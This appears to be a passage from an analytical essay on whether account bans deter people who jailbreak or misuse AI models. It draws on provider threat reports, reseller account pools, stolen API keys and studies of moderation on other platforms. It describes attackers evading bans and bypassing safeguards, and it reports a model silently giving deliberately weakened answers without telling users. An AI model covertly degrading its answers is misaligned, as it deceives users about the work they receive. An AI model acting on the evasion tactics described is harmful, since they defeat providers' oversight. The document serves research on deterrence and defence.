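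Stories of unexplained bans could even weaken deterrence, because the threat of a ban discourages a jailbreak attempt only if the attempt makes a ban more likely. Suppose a ban would cost an attacker $200 and an attempt carries a 20 percent risk of one. If the attacker believes that people who follow the rules are never banned, the attempt has an expected cost of $40. If the attacker believes that 5 percent of them are banned anyway, the attempt adds only 15 percentage points of risk, and its expected cost falls to $30. Someone who would gain $35 from a jailbreak would be deterred in the first case but not in the second.

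### Visible and silent sanctions

A provider can also penalise users without telling them. Anthropic briefly did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI systems without informing the user. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. When requests about hacking or biology set off a filter, they went to a weaker model and the user saw a notice.

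Researchers protested within hours, and the next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the measure visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's promise that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that developers would see a reason for any refusal. Anthropic's safety document, the *System Card* (2026), records the change in a revision dated 11 June. The measure targeted people developing competing models, not jailbreakers, and closed no accounts, so it is useful here mainly for comparing the two kinds of sanction.

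A silent sanction can't frighten the person it affects, who doesn't know about it, but it can discourage people who know that the provider sometimes uses it. Suppose a criminal would gain $30 from a piece of malware but thinks there is an even chance that the model has quietly spoiled the code. If checking the code is impractical, the attempt is worth only $15. The doubt lowers g even for people with nothing to lose from a ban, but honest users have the same doubt about their own answers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that several researchers were hesitant to use Fable because they could not tell whether their work would trigger the measure.

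The same essay suggests that one reason for silence is that visible blocks give attackers feedback they can use to improve their attempts. Commenters disagreed about how long silence would keep that feedback from them. One expected a well-resourced opponent to recognise the weakened answers within hours, while another doubted that someone who had never seen the full-strength model could easily do so. Silence also keeps users from learning that a filter has misjudged them. They can't complain, so the provider loses information it needs to improve the filter.

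Visible blocks have another drawback if the provider rarely follows them with bans. After ten blocks and no ban, an attacker knows that a filter reacted every time. If they treat each block as a detection, the earlier estimate of about 8 percent applies to e alone instead of d × e. That may be a mistake, because a filter can block a request without anyone investigating the account. A notice that repeated blocks may lead to a review would at least warn them that the provider counts blocks.

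### Why providers hold back

A ban costs a provider future revenue, and more of it when the customer is a business. If a company pays $25 a month for each of 70 employees, the provider gives up $21,000 a year by banning it. Other companies may hear of the ban and choose a competitor that seems less likely to cut them off suddenly. The writer who reported that 70 colleagues had been suspended argued that no business can safely depend on a provider that punishes everyone for one person's behaviour.

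Complaints can also change policy quickly, as they did in June, when they came from researchers Anthropic had reason to listen to. A provider would probably give less weight to complaints from a banned jailbreaker. But a filter that catches jailbreakers also catches some researchers, and the provider may not know which it has banned until someone complains.

Careful review takes staff time. At OpenAI, trained reviewers assess flagged accounts by looking at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Banned users can appeal for another review, and Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. A provider can save staff time by banning automatically, which risks more mistakes, or by reviewing only the most dangerous cases and leaving minor jailbreaks unpunished.

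Warnings and temporary limits cost a provider less than bans because it keeps the customer, so attackers have more reason to expect them. But these penalties are also milder. If a provider slows an account for a day instead of closing it, L may fall from $200 to a few dollars, which would deter few people even if the penalty were certain.

### What commits providers to act

A provider's published terms require users to follow its rules but leave the provider free to overlook violations, and some of its own promises limit its power to ban. For example, OpenAI's European terms require it to act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account for a breach. The rules do make a ban easier to defend, since users can't claim that jailbreaking was allowed. Permission schemes also make bans easier to defend. Anthropic, for instance, lets security and biology researchers apply for access with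 adjusted safeguards, so those who qualify have less excuse for bypassing the standard ones.

Regulators can require companies to disclose how they enforce their rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires Anthropic to report on moderation, enforcement and complaints for only some features of Claude.ai. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) confirms that the company takes action against accounts as well as content. Regular reports would make it harder for a company to abandon enforcement quietly, but a company can meet the requirement by accurately reporting that it banned very few people.

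Governments can also give providers a reason not to tolerate jailbreaking. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an alleged way to jailbreak them. Anthropic complied by withdrawing the models from everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access to Fable a little over two weeks later, after working with the government.

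After an episode like this, a provider has more to fear from a serious jailbreak than from losing a subscriber. It may prefer to ban a dangerous attacker even if nobody else hears of it, which would make it a firm provider in Kreps and Wilson's sense, at least in such cases. Attackers could also find this firmness easier to believe because it comes from outside pressure. However, the government's complaint was about a jailbreak method, and banning the person who found a method doesn't get rid of it. The same pressure may therefore lead the provider to spend on better filters instead of on investigating accounts.

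## What attackers did after AI providers banned them

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models, and a few of these reports describe what those people did after being banned. Some returned to the same service. Others moved to a competitor, carried on without the model, or replaced their lost accounts in bulk. Hardly any of these cases involve jailbreaking in the strict sense. In the hacking cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the models refused openly malicious requests, and the operators mostly asked for help that looked innocent on its own, such as debugging ordinary code. But someone banned for running a scam faces much the same choice afterwards as someone banned for jailbreaking.

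### Returning to the same service

In October 2024, OpenAI disrupted a covert Russian campaign to sway public opinion, which it called "Stop News". The campaign ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK, and a marketing company appeared to be behind it. A year later, OpenAI reported banning another set of accounts that were producing material for the same fake outlets, and classed the case as "recidivist".

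The operators now rarely asked for images, though they had generated an unusual number in 2024. Instead they had ChatGPT write scripts for short news videos and, in the most elaborate cases, prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could not establish which generators they used. By January 2025, three months after the exposure, an AI-generated newsreader was praising Russia on the operation's TikTok channel.

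The drop in images is the closest thing to a deterrent effect in any of these reports, although the operators still came back to ChatGPT. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, dated the drop to when OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation. This could be restrictive deterrence, like the shorter visits by computer intruders who saw a warning, but the operators may have decided that video worked better. If they did become more cautious, the publicity may have mattered more than the ban, because journalists and social media companies then knew what to look for.

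OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation's reach from the third to the second category on a six-point scale because researchers had found that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites, which had earned it the higher rating, were probably fictional. The ban was not the reason. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, but one of its YouTube channels had about 255,000 views.

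In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the person who carried out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The ban was for violent content, not jailbreaking. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to the Canadian government. Software flagged the account, and human reviewers decided that it broke the rules but did not show the kind of credible and imminent plan that OpenAI then required before contacting the police. When the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account.

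OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who opened new accounts, but it missed this one. O'Leary promised to improve the system and to focus on the most dangerous offenders. It is unclear from the letter when the person opened the second account or what they used it for, so the case is poor evidence about whether the ban changed their behaviour. The case is more useful as evidence of how well OpenAI links accounts, because if it needed a name in the news to connect these two, it has probably also missed other banned users who returned.

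Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report discussed earlier, describes an operator in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and expects the operator to try again, so it has built detection around the operation's habits. Some of the 29 accounts may not have been replacements for banned ones, because Anthropic says the operator rotated between accounts partly to get around usage limits.

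OpenAI reports more generally that scam centres very often respond to disruption by trying to start again with some changes to their behaviour. This is the closest thing in any of the reports to a statement of how common returns are, but OpenAI gives no figures, and it applies the claim especially to large organisations that live off fraud.

### Moving to another provider

In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it named "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic disrupted and exposed an influence operation on Claude, and OpenAI recognised the same actor behind both. OpenAI cites this as a striking example of how attackers can move between models.

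This looks like displacement, but the order of events does not establish it. The actor may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's ban, or may have used both services all along and lost one of them first. Many attackers use several models at once. In the same report, OpenAI describes Chinese-speaking operators who used ChatGPT to write phishing emails while looking into how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. If OpenAI bans people like these, they already know of an alternative and lose only one of several tools, so L in the decision rule is small for them.

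OpenAI made the A2Z connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail about its own case. A year later, OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its own platform, and Anthropic then found and removed an account that was producing batches of 50 political tweets designed to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic does not say explicitly whether the account belonged to the person OpenAI had caught, though that is the natural reading. If so, this person had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban, was also using Claude, and lost access to both.

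Attackers lose more from a ban when companies share tips about them. Suppose an attacker values access to each of two services at $100. If the companies act separately, the attacker loses at most $100 from one ban, and less if the other service is nearly as good. If a ban from one usually leads to a ban from the other, the attacker stands to lose close to $200. This can deter attackers only if they know about the cooperation, which the companies publicise by crediting each other's tips. But sharing tips can't stop attackers from using models on their own computers.

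One provider's refusal to help can make little difference to a large organisation. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user stopped for a while, then returned at the end of the month and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and broadly followed the original plan.

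This displacement followed a refusal, as OpenAI had not yet banned the account. The user had lost only one answer and was comfortable enough to bring the finished work back to ChatGPT. The user's other documents described an organisation with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts, and AI models running on its own machines. Losing a ChatGPT account would hardly affect such an organisation, so there is no reason to think a ban would have achieved more than the refusal did.

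### Carrying on without the model

Banning an attacker's ChatGPT account doesn't affect their accounts on other services. In 2025, OpenAI banned a small network that it called "Nine—emdash Line", which probably originated in China. Its members had used ChatGPT to write posts attacking the Philippine president and Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists, among others. OpenAI acknowledges that the network continued to operate on X after the ban, and Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of it there.

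The ban took away the tool the network had used to write its posts. It is unknown whether the operators then wrote their own, used another model or recycled old material. Any of these might have slowed the propaganda down, which would be useful even if the ban didn't deter them. But most of the posts written with ChatGPT had drawn little or no response, so the ban had little harm left to prevent.

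The network may have resurfaced in 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups of accounts, one of which made cartoons about American tariffs. An X account that posted one of these cartoons had also posted images of the Philippine president that Nine—emdash Line had shared earlier. OpenAI rightly considers this insufficient to prove a connection, since anyone can repost an image.

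Members of the other group, which blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, had planned for enforcement. In work reports that they asked ChatGPT to edit, they discussed how to keep their Facebook accounts active for a long time and recommended having spare ones. These plans concerned Facebook's rules, but the group probably had the same attitude to OpenAI's. People who include bans in their work plans treat them as a routine part of the work. For them e may already be close to 1, so more reliable enforcement would not change what they expect.

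Some operations depend even less on AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives set up in Latin America. They hired local people who seem not to have known whom they were working for, and who produced much of the centre's published research themselves. OpenAI closed the operatives' accounts but had no control over the centre's employees.

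### Replacing accounts in bulk

The cases so far involve a few dozen accounts at most, or numbers that the providers have not disclosed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic counts more than 16 million exchanges, and attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

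Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, which offer access to models through large pools of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

These figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account. If nobody replaced it, losing an average account would have cut the campaigns' total output by about one part in 24,000. Even if Anthropic had closed 1,000 of the reseller's 20,000 accounts in a day, 95 percent would have stayed open. To seriously disrupt such a campaign, a provider has to recognise that the accounts are linked and close most of them at once. Anthropic has built tools for spotting coordinated activity, but has not disclosed what share of the accounts it closed or how quickly the resellers recovered.

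Resellers also shield customers who misuse a model from the direct effects of a ban. When Anthropic closes an account, the reseller has to replace it, while the customer keeps the same subscription and may not notice. The customer's L is therefore close to zero, whatever they believe about d and e. Bans can still affect customers indirectly if replacing accounts becomes so expensive that resellers raise their prices.

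The campaigns did respond quickly when they had more to gain. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has since begun working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models, which would reduce the gain from copying rather than increase the penalty for being caught. This may be the more promising approach to copying, since resellers absorbed individual bans so easily. It is harder to apply to jailbreaks, where the attacker often needs only one good answer.

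Attackers who steal access lose even less when it is cut off. Companies that build on Claude use API keys, which are credentials that let their software call the model and charge the cost to their account. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment for it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If Anthropic disables a stolen key, the attacker has to find another, but the customer it belonged to loses service and gets the bill.

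### Penalties beyond a ban

Microsoft did more than ban a group it calls Storm-2139, in a case closer to jailbreaking than most of the others. By Microsoft's account, members used stolen customer credentials to get into the company's Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to other people, who used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the access and, in December 2024, sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer cases to the police.

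Members of the group reacted by speculating in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. None of the banned groups above is known to have reacted this way. People who expect to open a new account the next morning have no reason to inform on their colleagues, but the lawsuit had raised L from the price of an account to possible damages, public exposure and perhaps prison.

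Fear of that kind might deter people, but Microsoft's account covers only the first weeks, so it doesn't show whether the members gave up. The seizure also took away part of the group's equipment, so any drop in their activity could be due to incapacitation rather than fear. And a lawsuit takes lawyers and investigators months of work, so a provider could sue only a tiny fraction of the people it bans.

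Legal penalties may worry some people who are not worried by a ban. In another case, OpenAI banned a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, where some workers had asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online fraud. These workers were evidently worried about prison, but they had not stopped by the time OpenAI banned them.

Some banned users may have been working under coercion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia where some users' conversations mentioned workers' debts, disciplinary fines, apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI cannot determine any individual's circumstances, but criminal groups in the region are known to trap people and force them to run scams. A worker in that position has far more to fear from their employer than from losing a ChatGPT account. A ban could deter only the people in charge, who may never type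 a prompt themselves. OpenAI shared information with the authorities and took steps to make it harder for the network to regain access, but it has not reported whether the network returned.

### The attackers who leave no case behind

None of these reports describes an attacker who stopped for fear of another ban. The later ones mostly introduce new groups. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, and the operations that Antoniuk covered followed in October. OpenAI had been publicising such bans since February 2024, so the publicity does not deter everyone. But the reports would look much the same if it had deterred most people, because OpenAI has nothing to investigate when someone decides not to attack, or is scared off for good by losing an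 account.

Publicly reported cases differ systematically from unreported ones, so they are not representative of attackers in general.

Providers choose to write about unusual attackers. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, and warns that they are not typical misuse. Its broader reviews are also selective. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. That is equivalent to fewer than six accounts for every 10,000 of the 1.45 million bans Anthropic made in the second half of 2025 alone.

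The attackers in threat reports also tend to have money and staff. One Russian network that OpenAI banned had drafted a proposal for interference campaigns in Africa with an annual budget of up to $600,000. Someone with that much at stake will make an effort to replace a banned account, while a student testing a jailbreak from a forum might not bother.

Suppose a provider bans ten professional groups and 990 amateurs, and eight of the groups and 99 of the amateurs return. The overall return rate is about 11 percent. But if the provider writes only about the professional groups, readers will see a rate of 80 percent and conclude that bans rarely work.

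Missed returns create the opposite bias. A provider can report a return only if it recognises the person, and the cases above suggest that it often needs outside help. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account after the perpetrator's name became public, made the A2Z connection through Anthropic's report, and cites a news site as evidence that Nine—emdash Line survived on X. Influence operations are easier to recognise because they publish their work, which lets investigators compare new posts with old ones. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get instructions for a weapon has strong reason to keep the result private, so the returns that matter most for safety are among the least likely to be reported.

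The number of known returns is consistent with very different rates of deterrence, as two imaginary providers show.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers banned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attackers who return | 50 | 800 |
| Share of returns the provider recognises | 20 percent | 1.25 percent |
| Returns the provider knows about | 10 | 10 |

Provider A's bans may have worked well and Provider B's may have mostly failed, yet both providers would publish the same ten cases. Even Provider A could not conclude that its bans deterred all 950 attackers who stayed away, since some of them will have had other reasons.

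The well-documented return of Stop News proves that a ban does not always keep an attacker out. The distillation campaigns prove that a well-funded attacker can treat bans as a routine part of operating. More cases like these could not show how common either outcome is, because they would still leave out the people who stopped.

Providers could better estimate how many banned users return by using data that only they have. A provider could follow a random sample of banned accounts and record how many of their owners it recognises again within, for example, six months. It could also hire testers to return after a ban and measure how many of them it recognises. If it recognised 1 percent of the banned users and a fifth of the testers, the true rate of return would be around 5 percent, provided that returning attackers were as easy to recognise as the testers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has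 published such figures.

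## Evidence from bans and crackdowns on other online services

Unlike AI providers' case reports, research on Reddit, Facebook, Wikipedia and websites that sell cyberattacks allows some comparison of what people do with and without a sanction.

### Closing a whole community

In 2015, Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, closed one forum that ridiculed fat people and another that was openly racist. In *You Can’t Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied 22,211 users of the fat-shaming forum and 3,347 users of the racist one. They matched each user with someone who posted in similar forums that stayed open and had an account of similar age, activity and popularity.

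After the closures, 21 percent of the fat-shaming forum's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of the users matched to them. For the racist forum, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. The users who stayed posted about as much as their matches did, but their hate speech fell by at least 80 percent. The data cover five to seven months after the closures. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the forums these users moved to, and replacements for the closed forums lasted only a few weeks.

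Fear of punishment is only one possible explanation. Reddit closed the forums but left most members free to post elsewhere on the site, so they mainly lost an audience. An insult that wins approval in one forum may win none in another, which would reduce the gain from posting it (g). The researchers also measured hate speech by counting words typical of the closed forums, and people may have had less use for those words elsewhere.

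Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour may have moved to other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that set up their own websites when Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who blame their looks for their lack of a partner. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and the 120 days after Reddit stopped members from posting.

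| Community | Users on Reddit | Users on new site | Posts on Reddit | Posts on new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that the Trump-supporter and incel communities each lost more than half their users and attracted fewer newcomers after moving from Reddit to new sites. Posting also dropped significantly after both moves, although the incels' total over the four months after the move was higher than before, perhaps because the new site grew after a poor start. The average user posted more on the new sites, mainly because the people who moved had already been the most active, but those people posted less than they had on Reddit. The Trump supporters' posts became more toxic and more hostile to opponents, while the incels' posts showed no clear change.

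If AI bans worked in the same way, half of a provider's jailbreakers could stop while the more committed half moved to a service with weaker safeguards. Fewer people would attempt jailbreaks, but the harm might not fall. However, both communities had leaders who organised the move, and a lone jailbreaker has no one to do that.

### Warnings and blocks for individuals

Facebook provides better evidence about individuals because its software treats very similar people differently. The software scores comments for how likely they are to break the rule against violence and incitement, hides those that score above one threshold, and deletes those that score above a higher one. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million comments by US adults to compare people whose comments scored just above and just below each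 threshold. Since these comments were almost equally bad, any sudden difference in what the commenters did next was probably due to Facebook's response.

Comments that scored below the threshold could still be deleted if users reported them, and other systems could leave up comments that scored above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and later violations fell by 0.06 per person, a deletion would reduce later violations by 0.12 per person.

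People with no recent violations got a warning when Facebook deleted their comment. Over the next week, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer comments per person than the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold, a drop of about half. The warned group also posted about a third fewer comments of any kind that week. After four weeks, the reduction in violations had grown to 0.19 per person, but the drop in overall commenting was no longer statistically significant.

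Facebook also gave one-day suspensions to people with one recent violation. The researchers left that day out of their count, so the results cannot be explained by people being unable to break the rules while suspended. Violations fell by 0.11 per person in the first week and by 0.28 over four weeks, though the figure for three weeks was not statistically significant.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring specific deterrence, but it leaves two other explanations open. Some people may have learned from the warning where the limit was and kept to it without fearing punishment. Others may have rephrased their threats so that the software scored them lower, which would reduce recorded violations without making anyone less threatening. Jailbreakers already know they are trying to get past a safeguard, so they have less to learn about the rules, and they have more practice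 at rephrasing.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on the commenter. This may be because Facebook warned people only when it deleted their comments, so those whose comments were hidden may not have noticed. But Facebook hid comments at a lower score than it required for deletion, so the two groups of commenters also differed.

In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion also led to 0.88 fewer violations by other participants. This can't have been general deterrence, because nothing on Facebook told them that a comment had been there. More likely, they had one less provocation to answer. A similar pattern on an AI service therefore wouldn't be enough to show general deterrence.

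Wikipedia's volunteer moderators block editors who harass others or fight over articles. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 established editors after their first temporary block. Within a week, 15.4 percent were blocked again. Within six months, 38.5 percent had been blocked again and 30 percent had left the community. The study did not include similar offenders who were not blocked, so it cannot establish whether the blocks reduced offending.

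In Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's study, longer blocks drove more editors away but had no apparent effect on how many reoffended, much as longer prison sentences add little deterrence. Editors who apologised reoffended less than average, and those who considered their block unfair reoffended more. Reoffending was also much lower when a moderator agreed to shorten the block. The researchers suggest that shortening blocks made the system seem fairer, but moderators may also be good at recognising people who are unlikely to offend again.

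### People who come back after a ban

Some banned Wikipedia editors return under another name. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) identified 8,551 cases in which moderators banned an account, its owner opened another, and moderators banned that one too. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the first ban. The new accounts were active for a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the originals, although 32 percent outlasted the account they replaced.

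Bans kept these people off Wikipedia for a few days, and their second period of activity was shorter than the first. That incapacitation is useful, but the bans plainly didn't deter them from returning. The study doesn't show how many others were deterred, because it leaves out people who never came back, people who came back and behaved, and people whose new accounts moderators failed to recognise. The last group could be large on some services. Niverthi and colleagues cite official Reddit figures showing that its moderators identify only 10 percent of ban evaders. An AI provider should do better than volunteer moderators, who cannot see payment details, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

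Bans for cheating in online games resemble AI bans more closely in one way, since a cheater may lose an account they paid for. Game companies often announce how many cheaters they have banned, but these totals measure deterrence no better than Anthropic's do. Some companies also ban cheaters in batches, well after detecting them, so that the makers of cheating software have more trouble working out how it was detected. But the delay weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, ten attempts without a ban lowered an attacker's estimate of the risk from 50 to about 8 percent. If every ban arrives a month late, someone who doesn't know about the delay can make ten attempts in a week and conclude that a ban is unlikely when it is almost certain.

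### Attack-for-hire websites

Websites known as booters charge customers $10 to $20 a month to flood someone else's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. These denial-of-service attacks are illegal in most countries, though many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal. Customers often use them to knock opponents out of online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams. Like jailbreakers, the customers are numerous, often young and unsure what will happen if they get caught.

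Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured how police action affected the number of attacks. They counted attacks using decoy computers that attackers tried to exploit, and checked these counts against totals that booters displayed on their websites. They used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given long-term growth and seasonal patterns such as school holidays. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number.

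*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods and more data sources to study a larger international campaign that began in December 2022. The table combines the results of both studies.

| Event | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30 percent | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | −24 percent | 3 weeks |
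| British police run search adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stops in the UK | 7 to 8 months |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21 percent | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and other actions, October 2018 | −40 percent | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32 percent | 10 weeks |
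| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | −20 to −40 percent | 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from publicity about court cases. Attacks fell after two of the sentencings but did not fall significantly after several others. The fall after the Mirai sentencing coincided with other events that may have disrupted the market. The researchers also identified falls in attacks first and then looked for causes, so they could have matched some falls to the wrong event.

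The police action most like a wave of account bans was a December 2016 operation against booters' customers, in which forces in 13 countries arrested 34 people and questioned and cautioned 101 suspects. Attacks were already low after the forum's booter section closed, so the operation's effect cannot be isolated.

Closing many booters at once reduced attacks for longer than closing one. Without the forum's booter section, customers had trouble finding a booter or exchanging information with other customers. After the FBI's seizures, some of the remaining booters could not handle the extra customers. These are mostly effects of disrupted supply, since a customer who can't find a working booter doesn't attack, whether or not they fear the police. Attacks recovered after each operation, as they would in Dilmé and Garrett's model of fading deterrence, but the arrival of new booters explains the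 recovery at least as well.

Crackdowns can also provoke people. In the weeks after the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled. Collier and colleagues believe the attacks were reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### Adverts that reached newcomers

The British adverts are better evidence about the effect of beliefs, because the booters kept running. When young people in the UK searched Google for booters, they saw a National Crime Agency notice saying that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks had been growing in both the UK and the United States in 2017. During the campaign, they stopped growing in the UK but grew faster in the United States. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

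Attacks on UK targets began to rise again within months of the last advert. Collier and colleagues infer that the campaign mostly kept new people from starting, rather than persuading existing customers to stop. This is consistent with the trial of warnings on a decoy pornography site, where many men turned back before doing anything illegal. The comparison with the United States depends on the assumption that attackers mostly target people in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

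Even here, Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts deterred people in the usual sense, by making them weigh a greater risk of punishment. They think the adverts worked by contradicting booter customers who told one another that the attacks were harmless and practically legal. An AI provider could not count on the same effect, because someone who has just had a request refused already knows that the company objects. They may not know, though, that the attempt itself breaks the rules.

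### Changed beliefs without lasting change in attacks

In December 2022, police in several countries took down 48 booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks), about half of those operating. They also charged six people in the United States and arrested a British teenager. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, but the total number of attacks fell only temporarily and recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues regard their estimate of the takedown's effect as an upper limit.

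Police took down 11 booters (DDoS-for-hire services) in a second wave in May 2023. All 11 returned, nine of them for the second time, and attacks did not clearly fall. The operators who gave up easily had left after the first wave, and those who remained had learned to buy a new web address quickly. Banning jailbreakers in waves could become less effective in the same way, because each wave leaves a more determined group.

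The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which showed a warning to anyone who registered. *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the campaign, argues that customers have a powerful reason to stay away if they suspect the next site belongs to the police. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the first wave, but visits dropped off within about a week of their peak.

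Forum posts suggest the campaign did change what people believed. Vu and colleagues read 1,704 posts on a large hacking forum and found that people now talked about the risk of arrest, while five years earlier they had mocked the police as incompetent. But there were few relevant posts. The forum's members had largely moved on to fraud and other schemes, so the people who became more afraid may not have been the ones launching attacks.

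Booter operators showed the clearest signs of fear. Several closed their sites shortly before the first wave, and 23 of the 48 booters that police targeted never returned. The day after the seizures, one operator wrote that the business had become too risky and that more police action was coming. Operators face prison and the loss of their income, while police rarely pursue customers. This difference fits the decision rule, because a higher chance of punishment matters most to people with a lot to lose. A jailbreaker with a cheap account is more like a customer than an operator.

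Some attacks had nobody behind them to frighten. Months after police had seized one booter, a customer's software was still sending it orders.

### A trial of specific deterrence

An AI provider could measure specific deterrence directly with a randomised trial. In borderline cases, where a reviewer could reasonably choose either a ban or a milder penalty, the provider would assign one of the two at random. It would then count how many people in each group made another jailbreak attempt within 30 days.

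Comparing recorded repeat attempts after bans and after warnings would overstate how well bans deter people. Warned users keep their accounts, where the provider can see what they do, but banned users have to open new accounts, which the provider may not recognise. Suppose 30 percent of each group try again, and the provider recognises half of the new accounts. It will record repeat attempts by 30 percent of warned users and 15 percent of banned users, so bans will seem to halve repeat attempts even though both groups tried again at the same rate.

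A fairer trial would lock both groups out for the same time. The provider could suspend everyone for 30 days, then tell a random half that they would permanently lose the suspended account if they made another attempt on any account, and tell the others that another attempt would restart the 30 days. Anyone who wanted to return early would need a new account, and the suspension would incapacitate both groups equally. The groups would differ only in the penalty they were threatened with, so a difference in attempts would be evidence of deterrence. The provider would have to carry out both threats, or users would learn that it was bluffing.

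The trial would need to be large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the two groups that return, and p their average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the threat of a permanent ban reduced returns from 30 to 27 percent, the provider would need about 3,550 people in each group. Imperfect account linkage raises this number quickly, because it shrinks the difference that the provider can see.

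| Share of returning accounts the provider recognises | Returns it records | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 and 27 percent | 3,550 |
| Half | 15 and 13.5 percent | 8,500 |
| One in ten | 3 and 2.7 percent | 48,000 |

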